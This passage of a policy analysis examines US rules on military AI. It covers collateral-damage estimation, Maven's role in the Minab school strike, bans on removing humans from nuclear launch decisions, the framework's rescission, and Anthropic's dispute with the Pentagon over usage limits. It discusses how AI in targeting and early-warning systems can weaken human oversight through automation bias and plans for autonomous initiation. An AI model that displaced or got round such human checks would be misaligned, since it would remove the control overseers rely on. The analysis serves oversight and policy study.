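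The second condition was that the people supervising the AI had to be trained, answer for the estimates themselves, and use "appropriate levels of judgment and care". This was stricter than the framework's general clause on human oversight, which let one person check the output and another answer for it. An operations officer who only glanced at the number before approving a strike would not have met the condition. Like the other bans, this one had no grace period and no waiver.

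### How the US military estimates collateral damage

The military's method for estimating collateral damage is older than its current AI tools. The Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes it in detail. A newer edition dates from July 2024, but the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) still has the same five levels of analysis.

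An analyst first confirms that someone has positively identified the target and that it is a valid military target. If not, the process stops. She then checks whether the target also serves civilians, and draws its outline on an image. She marks a hazard area around the outline, using a radius large enough for almost any non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory. Next she looks for homes, schools, hospitals and other protected or civilian objects inside that area. If she has no image less than 90 days old, she must tell the commander about the added risk.

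If the hazard area contains nothing of concern, the estimate is "low" and the analysis ends at level 1. Otherwise the estimate is "high" and the analysis moves up a level. At each level, planners accept more restrictions on the weapon to shrink the hazard area. At level 2 they consider precision-guided weapons in general, and at level 3 they match the weapon to the target more closely. Level 4 requires the warhead to explode inside the target building or underground, so that walls or soil absorb the fragments.

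Level 5 estimates how many civilians the attack would kill or injure. Any target that also serves civilians requires this analysis. The commander then has to judge whether the expected harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and whether to refer the decision to someone more senior.

In an invented example, an ammunition store stands 80 metres from a clinic. The hazard radius is 300 metres at level 1 and 200 metres at level 2, so both casualty estimates are high. At level 3, the planners choose a smaller bomb with a radius of 60 metres. The estimate is then low, and the strike can go ahead with that bomb.

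If the clinic is only 15 metres away, the analyst may have to go to level 5. She expects 40 people in the clinic by day and four at night, and thinks the blast would kill or injure a quarter of them. That gives ten casualties by day and one at night, so the commander has a strong reason to wait for dark. But if an AI tool had wrongly classified the clinic as abandoned, the estimate would have been zero at any hour, and the calculation would not have revealed the mistake.

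The estimate can also determine who decides whether to strike. Commanders have sometimes needed a more senior officer's approval for strikes expected to cause more than a set number of civilian casualties. If that number is five and an AI tool predicts four casualties instead of six, the commander can approve the strike without the senior officer. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that, without such a number, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable.

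Even a careful estimate assumes that weapons work as designed, and it does not account for people in passing cars or secondary explosions. Another Defense Daily article includes the argument that the military may systematically overestimate casualties in some cases and underestimate them in others. The Pentagon maintains that its process is rigorous and that it updates the estimation method using analysis of actual strikes. An AI model trained on past estimates instead of the results of strikes would also learn any errors in those estimates.

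### Where AI could enter

The Joint Staff reduces the method to five questions. AI could help with all of them, but the casualty ban clearly covered only two.

| Question before a strike | What AI could do | Framework rule that best fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Has someone positively identified the target? | Match images and reports to a military site | High-impact definition |
| Are civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? | Find schools and hospitals, or detect people | Casualty ban |
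| Would another weapon or method reduce the harm? | Compare weapons, fuzes and aiming points | High-impact definition |
| How many civilian casualties are likely? | Predict the number | Casualty ban |
| Is the harm excessive, and should someone more senior decide? | Summarise the evidence or recommend an answer | Duty to obey the law, and the high-impact definition |

The framework did not define "trained personnel", but the military has its own qualification for this work. Analysts take a five-day course and must score at least 80% on both a practical and a written exam. The course's one hour on automated estimation software comes after the exams and is not required for qualification. An analyst could therefore have counted as trained without showing that she could spot a software error. When time is short, aircrew or forward observers may make a rougher estimate themselves. The Joint Staff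 calls this a "degraded mode".

The ban's larger weakness was that it did not clearly cover identifying the target, on which the other questions depend. According to a footnote in the Joint Staff's instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that attributed half of those in Afghanistan to misidentification. If software labels a school as a barracks, an analyst may search the surrounding streets for civilians and assume that the people inside are soldiers. It would be a stretch to treat that label as a finding about noncombatants if the software's only task was to identify the building's use.

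### Whether targeting advice was high-impact

The minimum practices could have filled this gap only if the agency classed the tool as high-impact. The framework's entries on biometric tracking and on classifying people as threats covered attacks on particular people, such as a suspected militant on a strike list. No entry mentioned choosing buildings, vehicles or military units as targets.

The framework gave no reason for this omission, and the White House almost certainly knew about the practice. In February 2024, eight months before the framework, the chief technology officer of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs operations in the Middle East, said that algorithms had helped identify targets for recent strikes in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, calls this the first such public statement by the US military about individual strikes. The drafters may have assumed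 that military policy already covered targeting, since the sentence after the list refers AI in weapons to Directive 3000.09 "and successor or related policies".

An agency could have used that sentence to argue that the minimum practices did not apply. Many guided missiles are semi-autonomous weapons, so software that chooses where to send them is arguably AI "used in" such a weapon. The "related policies" could include targeting doctrine. The agency could also have argued that commanders rely on imagery, analysts and lawyers too, so the software's output was only one of many inputs.

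The framework is better read as treating targeting advice as often high-impact. A list of recommended targets can be a principal basis for a decision to attack, and attacking the wrong building endangers people's safety and rights. The framework's list of high-impact uses was open-ended, so the absence of an entry on targeting proves little. Software that recommends a building before anyone has chosen a missile is also not part of the missile. On the other reading, a tool that proposed thousands of targets could have been subject to neither the minimum practices nor the weapons review.

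### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the text, which is unclassified but not public, and described it in June in an article that NDTV republished. According to Bloomberg, a new chapter on the future of targeting envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, humans currently initiate the action, so the change would move them from in the loop (initiating) to on the loop (monitoring). The chapter adds that faster warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

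The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not provide them.

Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is consistent with the doctrine if the official was describing present systems and the chapter future ones. But the statement does not define "critical." Approving a strike surely qualifies, but the Pentagon might not include the earlier step in which software reduces a database of many thousands of sites to a shortlist, even though that step determines which sites the commander considers.

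Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons with senior approval and does not require humans to select all targets. Defense One (2026) was therefore too broad when it wrote in March that Pentagon policy still required humans to do so. Its statement may be accurate for planned air strikes, where officers approve targets in advance.

### AI in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026, while NSM-25 and the framework were still in force. Centcom used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders plan and coordinate operations. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command uses Maven.

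US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, told GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. These figures don't measure how carefully people checked the targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, said humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

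### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that the Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. Centcom declined at the time to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had played a role.

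*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, is the fullest public account and draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The school stood on land that once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the two by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An intelligence analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

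The site therefore kept its old military classification. It went into Maven with other potential targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Staff had once spent hours preparing such lists, but Maven did much of the work in several minutes. According to the officials, some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

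The officials also blamed cuts to the teams that help commanders avoid civilian harm. According to ProPublica, the teams' work includes mapping in real time where civilians are before an attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reduced Centcom's team from ten people to one, and no member of any such team reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was customary but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether it would have revealed the school.

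These accounts do not establish that AI caused the strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* rightly points out that the reporting does not show an AI system independently deciding to attack a school. People had left the wrong classification in the database, and that error could have led to the same strike through a slower process. The officials claim only that overreliance on AI contributed, along with old intelligence, haste and staff cuts. That is plausible, but it comes from anonymous descriptions of an unpublished report. Defense One went further in March, concluding that Maven lets targeting move faster than humans can validate the targets, but it had only the preliminary findings.

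Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, argued in April that it would be a mistake to blame the technology rather than the Pentagon's decision-making process. Her argument is consistent with the officials' later account, because how far staff relied on Maven was part of that process. If staff expected the software to catch errors it was not built to catch, they had not understood its limitations. The framework's practices on operator training and overreliance addressed this problem. Centcom had to follow those practices only if Maven's use was high-impact, and its classification is not public. The officials do not describe AI estimating casualties at Minab, so their account is not evidence of a breach of the casualty ban.

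More AI might have helped identify the school, which operated openly. Several targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg that software could check targets against public sources such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the work. But staff who already expected too much of Maven may check even less when it flags no problem.

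In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. It concluded that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target, a duty that applies with or without AI. The Pentagon had still not published its own report in October. The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that Hegseth's advisers wanted to withhold it until after the midterms at the earliest. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it.

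### How to tell whether a person exercised judgment

An officer's recorded approval shows who accepted a target, but not whether she examined it. An investigator would first need to know how long she had to review it. The "several minutes" at Minab refers to preparing target lists, not to the time reviewers spent on each site. The investigator should therefore ask for logs showing when each reviewer opened and closed each target's file. If 20 officers share 1,000 targets and work ten hours each, they have 12 minutes per target. That may be enough to confirm a missile battery in a new photograph, but hardly enough to trace how the use of a walled compound has changed over ten years.

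The investigator should also compare the number of recommended targets the reviewers rejected with the number they should have rejected. Suppose they rejected five of the 1,000. Independent analysts then recheck a random 100 of the remaining 995 and find three that are not military sites. The approved list probably contained about 30 such errors, while the reviewers caught at most five. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate, but it is much better evidence than the rejection rate alone.

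Next, the investigator should reconstruct what each reviewer saw, especially the date of the newest image and when someone last confirmed the site's function, and whether the reviewer could open notes in other databases. For the casualty estimate, the records should identify the analyst, the level of analysis and any AI output the analyst used. If a reviewer in the Minab case saw only the words "Revolutionary Guard facility", she had little to judge, but if she saw the 2018 image with the play markings, her approval would need a very different explanation.

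Finally, the investigator should ask who could remove a target from the list, and whether anyone did in the days before the attack. Interviews matter as much as logs, because an officer may have had the formal power to refuse a target but believed her superiors would restore it to meet the demand for an overwhelming first day. Reviewers had no power to stop the strike if they could only mark a target as doubtful while the order to the missile crew went ahead.

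## Keeping a human in decisions to use nuclear weapons

Agencies could decide how closely a person had to supervise most military AI, but nuclear weapons were an exception. The last of the nine bans in the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* prohibited agencies from using AI to remove "a human 'in the loop'" from the main steps of a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons, and no official could waive this ban.

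The ban lapsed with the framework in June 2026. But it repeated an older commitment that US officials had made in a defence policy review and to other governments. Congress also wrote part of that commitment into law.

### What the ban covered

The ban covered "actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President". An officer who judges whether a radar signal is a missile helps inform the decision, and a crew that launches a missile executes it. A simpler ban on letting AI fire nuclear weapons would have covered only the crew's work.

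The word "critical" narrowed the ban, but the framework neither defined the word nor named anyone to decide what it covered. Confirming that an attack is under way is surely critical. Translating a foreign leader's speech usually isn't, but it could be if the speech contained an ultimatum and the President had ten minutes to answer.

The ban also covered only decisions by the President about nuclear weapons. If AI predicted that an enemy was about to fire a nuclear missile, and a US commander destroyed the launcher with an ordinary bomb, the ban would not have applied, because nobody would have decided to use a US nuclear weapon. The enemy might still respond with a nuclear weapon. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that reassurances about a human in the loop overlook such "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop a missile before it takes off. The objection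 is correct about what the ban covered. The prediction tool would probably have counted as a high-impact use, but a Chief AI Officer could waive the safeguards for such uses.

The ban applied to decisions to "initiate or terminate" nuclear use. If the President ordered strikes in two waves and the enemy offered a ceasefire after the first, a person had to be able to call off the second. Software that cancelled it automatically would also have breached the ban. An enemy who learned how to trigger an automatic stop could use it to halt the US response.

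Like the other bans, this one depended on intent, so it would have done little to stop an agency from keeping its warning officers but giving them less time with each software upgrade.

### From warning to launch

The table divides a US nuclear response to an attack into five simplified steps. The framework did not list these steps, so the last two columns apply its general wording to each.

| Step | What happens | What a person had to do | What AI could still help with |
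|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites and radars detect possible missiles | Check the alarm | Filtering signals and tracking objects |
| Assessment | Officers work out whether the attack is real and where it is heading | Reach the judgement | Comparing sensors and pointing out contradictions |
| Conference | The President consults senior advisers | Advise and decide | Summarising evidence and modelling the options |
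| Order | The President proves his identity and a command centre sends a coded order | Give, authenticate and send the order | Protecting the network from hackers |
| Launch | Crews verify the order and fire | Verify and fire | Monitoring equipment for faults |

Whether a person took part is easy to tell for the President's choice or the crew's launch, but harder at the warning stage. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that existing early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. An officer who examines every alarm but never sees the signals that the software discards can catch a false alarm but not a missed attack. The framework did not settle whether this kind of review was enough human involvement.

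AI that only supported these steps still had to meet other rules. Warning software would almost certainly have counted as high-impact, so the agency would have had to test it in a realistic context. This is hard because no country has recorded a large nuclear missile attack. Engineers have to use test launches and simulations, and a real attack may look different from both.

A human in the loop does not have to be the country's leader. Schwartz and Horowitz, in *Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand", a system meant to guarantee a counterstrike even if an American attack destroyed the leadership. Under certain conditions, it could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator. They add that the analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin want the United States to build its own version.

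The framework would have prohibited a US system that concluded by itself that Washington had been destroyed and then fired missiles under a president's advance order. It is less clear whether the ban covered a system that left the launch to a human operator. The better reading is that it did if software alone established that the President was dead, because nobody would have checked the fact on which the launch depended.

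### The 2022 commitment

The framework's drafters borrowed most of the ban's wording. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a paper on responsible practices to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) quotes a joint statement in which the three countries promised "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing their decisions on nuclear use. They described this as long-standing policy.

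The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), which set out the Biden administration's nuclear strategy that October, contains almost the same sentence as the framework, but it commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop "in all cases". It would therefore also rule out a simple timer that launched missiles, whereas the framework applied only to AI.

The review presents this commitment as one of several protections against accidental or mistaken use. Others include sensors that back each other up, several layers of control over missiles on alert, and forces that can survive a first attack. Because those forces can survive, the President does not have to launch before enemy missiles land. The department says there would be time for full deliberation in "the most plausible scenarios". But the United States also keeps the ability to launch during an attack, when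 the people in the loop would have the least time to think.

### The political declaration on military AI

The State Department tried to turn the commitment into an international norm. On 16 February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, it released a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. One of its 12 principles called on states to keep human control over nuclear decisions, in nearly the same words Britain, France and the United States had used. No other country publicly signed the declaration.

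The revised declaration of November 2023 has ten principles and does not mention nuclear weapons. Depp explains that many countries were reluctant to agree to limits on nuclear weapons because they thought doing so would legitimise the weapons. Without the nuclear clause, the declaration attracted far more support. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, counts 31 supporting countries at the announcement and 49 by January 2024, and Depp counts more than 50 by March 2024.

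The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) is still relevant to nuclear command because it covers all military AI. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) point out that this includes software that only supports decisions. Steene is a Pentagon official who helped develop the declaration. States that endorse the declaration should have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of "high-consequence applications", train users to resist automation bias, and be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. If a system keeps learning after deployment, they should monitor it to check that its critical safety features have not degraded.

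These are sensible requirements for warning software, but a country could meet all of them and still let a machine order a launch. The declaration is not legally binding, but the framework required US agencies' military AI to follow the declaration's "principles and measures". Since the framework referred to the November version, it needed its own nuclear ban to restore what the negotiators had removed.

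Kahn suggested that the nuclear powers make a separate commitment on human control, which she thought "could be an easy win" because the United States, Britain and France already accepted the principle. Depp, however, expected resistance from Russia, and noted that India, Pakistan and Israel had neither made statements on human control of nuclear weapons nor signed the declaration.

The principle appeared again in September 2024 at another summit on military AI, in Seoul. According to Fortune (2024), the summit's non-binding "Blueprint for Action" called it essential to keep human control over all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons, but China did not sign. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that more than 60 countries signed the Seoul text, but only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed its successor.

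Work on the US declaration may have slowed as well. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* describes the declaration's help for other countries as work "previously done". This wording is only weak evidence of a slowdown, and it doesn't show that the United States has withdrawn its endorsement.

### Agreement with China and a provision from Congress

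President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, three weeks after the White House issued the framework. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's official summary echoed this, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports. Jake Sullivan, then the National Security Adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024) that the two countries had never made the statement before, although Liang writes that they "renewed" the commitment.

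The Lima statement is narrower than the framework's ban because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warning that leads to it or the steps that carry it out. A country could let software alone confirm an incoming attack, have its leader approve the response, and still claim to have complied. The published readout includes no way for either side to verify what the other does. Even so, China had declined to sign the Seoul text two months earlier, so its agreement to any statement on the subject was a real change.

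Congress added its own provision to the defence act for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three things to protect: how weapons function, how the military validates messages from command authorities, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

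Section 1638 is a statement of policy, not an enforceable ban. It sets no penalty, requires no report and limits no spending. It requires human action only in executing a decision, so it covers the crew that launches a missile but not the officer who judges whether a warning is real. Congress was more welcoming of AI in early warning, and in the same section described the technology as an opportunity to strengthen the security of warning and communications networks and make planning more efficient, as long as particular care was taken to keep critical weapons and systems secure.

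Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, claims in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it "ensures" that AI will strengthen human decision-making. The provision uses the word "should", which does not ensure this. Encode also calls the provision the first US policy on AI in nuclear command, but the framework had addressed the subject two months earlier.

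| Text | Did it require a person to help inform the decision? | Did it require a person to make or carry it out? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Yes | Yes | Policy of the Biden administration |
| US declaration, February 2023 | Yes | Yes | Not binding |
| Revised declaration, November 2023 | No | No | Not binding |
| Framework, October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Binding on agencies until June 2026 |
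| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | No | To make it | Not binding |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | No | To carry it out | Statute, but only a statement of policy |

### Whether a person would catch a false warning

The main objection to all these promises is that a person in the loop may approve the machine's mistake. If an officer's screen shows only "attack probability 95%", she has only the software's estimate to go on. The President is further from the sensors and knows even less about where the number came from.

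Warning systems have made serious mistakes. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had entered the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alert.

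In both cases, people could check the computer's answer, the Americans against the original sensor data and Petrov against his own idea of how a war would begin. AI that combines data from all the sensors into one assessment could remove the first check, and staff who have learned to trust the AI may stop using the second.

A hypothetical example shows the value of an independent check. Suppose a real attack occurs on average once in 1,000 years, and a warning system always detects it but also raises a false alarm once every ten years. The system would raise an average of 100 false alarms for every real one, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

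A second sensor might also detect every real attack but wrongly confirm only one false alarm in 1,000. It would confirm the 100 real attacks and ten false alarms, so about 91% of the confirmed alarms would be real. But if the same software interprets both sensors and repeats its mistake half the time, the second sensor would confirm 5,000 false alarms, and that share would fall to about 2%. In either case, the officer's screen would show two sensors in agreement.

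Supporters of AI in warning systems reply that it can give people better information and more time. Agahi writes that AI could improve how the military processes, verifies and presents warnings. Steene and Jenks quote a US fact sheet, according to which faster, higher-quality information could help leaders avoid unintended escalation. In 1983, for instance, Petrov might have learned within seconds that he was probably looking at a reflection if he had had a program that accounted for the angle of the sun.

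Software that gives officers reasons to doubt an alarm would be an improvement. The argument that better software would give the President more time to decide is less certain. Cutting the assessment of a warning from six minutes to two would free four minutes, but commanders might use them to prepare a faster launch, or an enemy might respond with missiles that arrive sooner.

The experiments on automation bias described earlier do not show how nuclear warning officers would behave, since none of them tested such officers. These officers may be more sceptical than the people in those studies, because they have seen false alarms and know the harm a mistake would do. But they may also be more afraid of dismissing a real attack.

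The objection is therefore a reason to regulate what the human sees, which the ban did not do. A stronger rule would have required that officers be able to open the original sensor data, and that at least one source of warning reach them without passing through the software that interprets the others.

### What remains since June 2026

The framework's nuclear ban no longer applies. The public text of NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), does not mention nuclear weapons. The memorandum ordered a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" within 90 days, by 3 September. The annex could restore the ban, adopt a weaker version or leave it out.

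Parts of the public text support keeping people in charge. The text requires AI to be controllable and defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals" who exercise authority. Software that ordered a launch by itself would be hard to reconcile with either provision. But neither requires a person to check a warning before it reaches the President.

Nuclear practice has not necessarily changed with the end of this AI policy. Launch codes, two-way checks between command centres and crews, and the President's authority over nuclear weapons are all much older than the framework, and the rescission did not abolish them. Section 1638 is a statute, so a president cannot repeal it by memorandum. The 2022 posture review did not depend on NSM-25, although any administration can replace its predecessor's nuclear policy.

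Better evidence that practice had changed would be a posture review that dropped the promise to keep a human in the loop, a procedure that let software confirm an attack, or a contract for an automated launch system. On 24 June, less than three weeks after the rescission, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that putting AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They report that work on the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems continues, but think the department's main effort is in planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

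The New Republic gives a more worrying account, citing contracts, government documents and commanders' statements as signs that the kind of AI the military used against Iran is coming to the nuclear arsenal. Both accounts may be right, because an intelligence tool that the Pentagon buys for conventional war can also help predict a nuclear launch without anyone treating it as part of nuclear operations.

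A classified rule could still restrain American officers, but it could not reassure other countries, whose beliefs about automation matter. Schwartz and Horowitz asked more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. Some participants were told that people controlled the strike, and others that an automated system would launch it if it detected NATO intervening.

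Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, a Bulgarian news article on the study, reports that with the automated system, the public was over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and the politicians were about 9% more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence. Although most participants did not change their position, the results suggest that a government could gain from automating its threats, or from pretending to. While its own rule is secret, Washington will have a weaker case for asking Russia and China to rule this out.

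## From January 2025 to June 2026: how the framework lost its support

The nuclear ban and the rest of the framework outlasted the Biden administration by more than 16 months. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had told officials to prepare NSM-25. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed his advisers to review what agencies had done under the revoked order and to identify anything that stood in the way of American dominance in AI.

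Neither step ended NSM-25. The 2023 order had called for the memorandum, but Biden issued it under his own signature, and its instructions to agencies did not depend on the order staying in force. Executive Order 14179 called only for a review, which could have led to a repeal. It required OMB to revise the civilian memorandum, M-24-10, but did not require a revision of NSM-25. Trump rescinded NSM-25 by name in June 2026, which suggests that it had remained in force until then.

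Officials appear to have said almost nothing in public about NSM-25's status during those months, and the White House appears never to have published any finding on it from the review. In *The National Security Memo on AI*, an article for the Institute for Law & AI, Shaw (2025) pointed out that Trump could informally tell agency heads to stop carrying out some provisions before he formally repealed anything. This makes the period hard to judge, because agency staff could have been legally bound by rules their superiors had told them to ignore, and a spoken instruction would leave no public record.

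### What analysts expected to survive

Shaw expected the passages on bias and discrimination to be removed first. He thought the provisions on testing and risk management might survive, because they placed no duties on private companies and resembled executive orders from Trump's first term. Those orders, from 2019 and 2020, had treated public trust as a condition for adopting AI. Shaw also expected Trump to keep or expand the efforts to slow China's progress and to supply data centres with power.

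Trump left the whole memorandum in place and then rescinded it all at once, rather than sorting through it in this way. Shaw had noted that the administration might find it more convenient to repeal the whole document and replace provisions as needed. His reasoning about which ideas the two administrations shared was sound, but shared ideas were not enough to keep the framework in place. Agencies have to follow the text in force, and officials cannot work out which tests to run from a shared belief in testing.

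He also predicted that repealing or revising M-24-10 would stop the framework from incorporating the memorandum's list of uses that affect people's rights. OMB replaced M-24-10 in April 2025, but it is unclear whether the list still applies under the framework.

### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued his *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* on 9 January 2026. The strategy aimed to make the military an "AI-first" force and treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than using imperfect AI. It listed rules on data sharing, testing, certification and contracting among the internal barriers to faster adoption, and it allowed a group of officials to waive requirements not set by statute.

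The strategy is better read as letting this group waive only the department's own rules. The framework's minimum practices came from a presidential memorandum, not a statute, so on a literal reading the group could have waived them too. But a Secretary of Defense cannot authorise his staff to set aside a president's instructions, and the framework reserved waivers to the Chief AI Officer. The strategy still changed programme managers' incentives, because one who held back a tool for ten weeks of testing would have been relying on the previous president's memorandum against her own Secretary's stated priority.

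In the strategy, Hegseth also ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a clause allowing "any lawful use". Such a clause lets the department use a model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's standard terms forbid it. The requirement appears in a subsection headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

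It is unclear whether a use that broke the framework would have been "lawful" in this sense. Because outsiders could not enforce the framework, a supplier that discovered its model was being used to guess people's religion from photographs would have had weak grounds to complain unless some other law prohibited that use.

### Two limits that Anthropic would not drop

The clause was central to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July 2025 the CDAO awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

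Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

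Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He objected to surveillance partly on technical grounds, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he accepted that the military makes operational decisions and said the exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas". He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

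According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the Pentagon held that it must be free to use a technology for any lawful purpose once it has acquired it. Officials answer to the President and Congress for military decisions, and a supplier that chooses among lawful uses takes part in those decisions without answering to either.

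There is also a practical argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) wrote that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. Suppose an intelligence unit has lawful authority to search a large set of phone records for a foreign spy's contacts in the United States. The unit's lawyers approve the search, but the supplier might call it mass surveillance. A commander who has built a system around the supplier's model needs to know before the search begins whether the supplier will allow it, and a department with dozens of suppliers could get dozens of different answers.

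Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, has described the company's limits more broadly. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he told CNBC in November 2026 that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. According to the undisputed facts in the California case, only the two limits remained by the end of the talks. Michael may have meant the terms before Anthropic offered to drop the others.

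### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but demanded that it accept all lawful uses of Claude by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Or he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct companies to supply what national defence requires.

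Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military. The formal notices followed on 4 March, under two procurement statutes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

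Governments normally apply such labels to companies with ties to foreign adversaries, because of the risk of spying or sabotage. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude, but required the company to keep supplying the model for up to six months. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that the Pentagon was still using Claude to support the bombing of Iran in late March.

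### What other suppliers accepted

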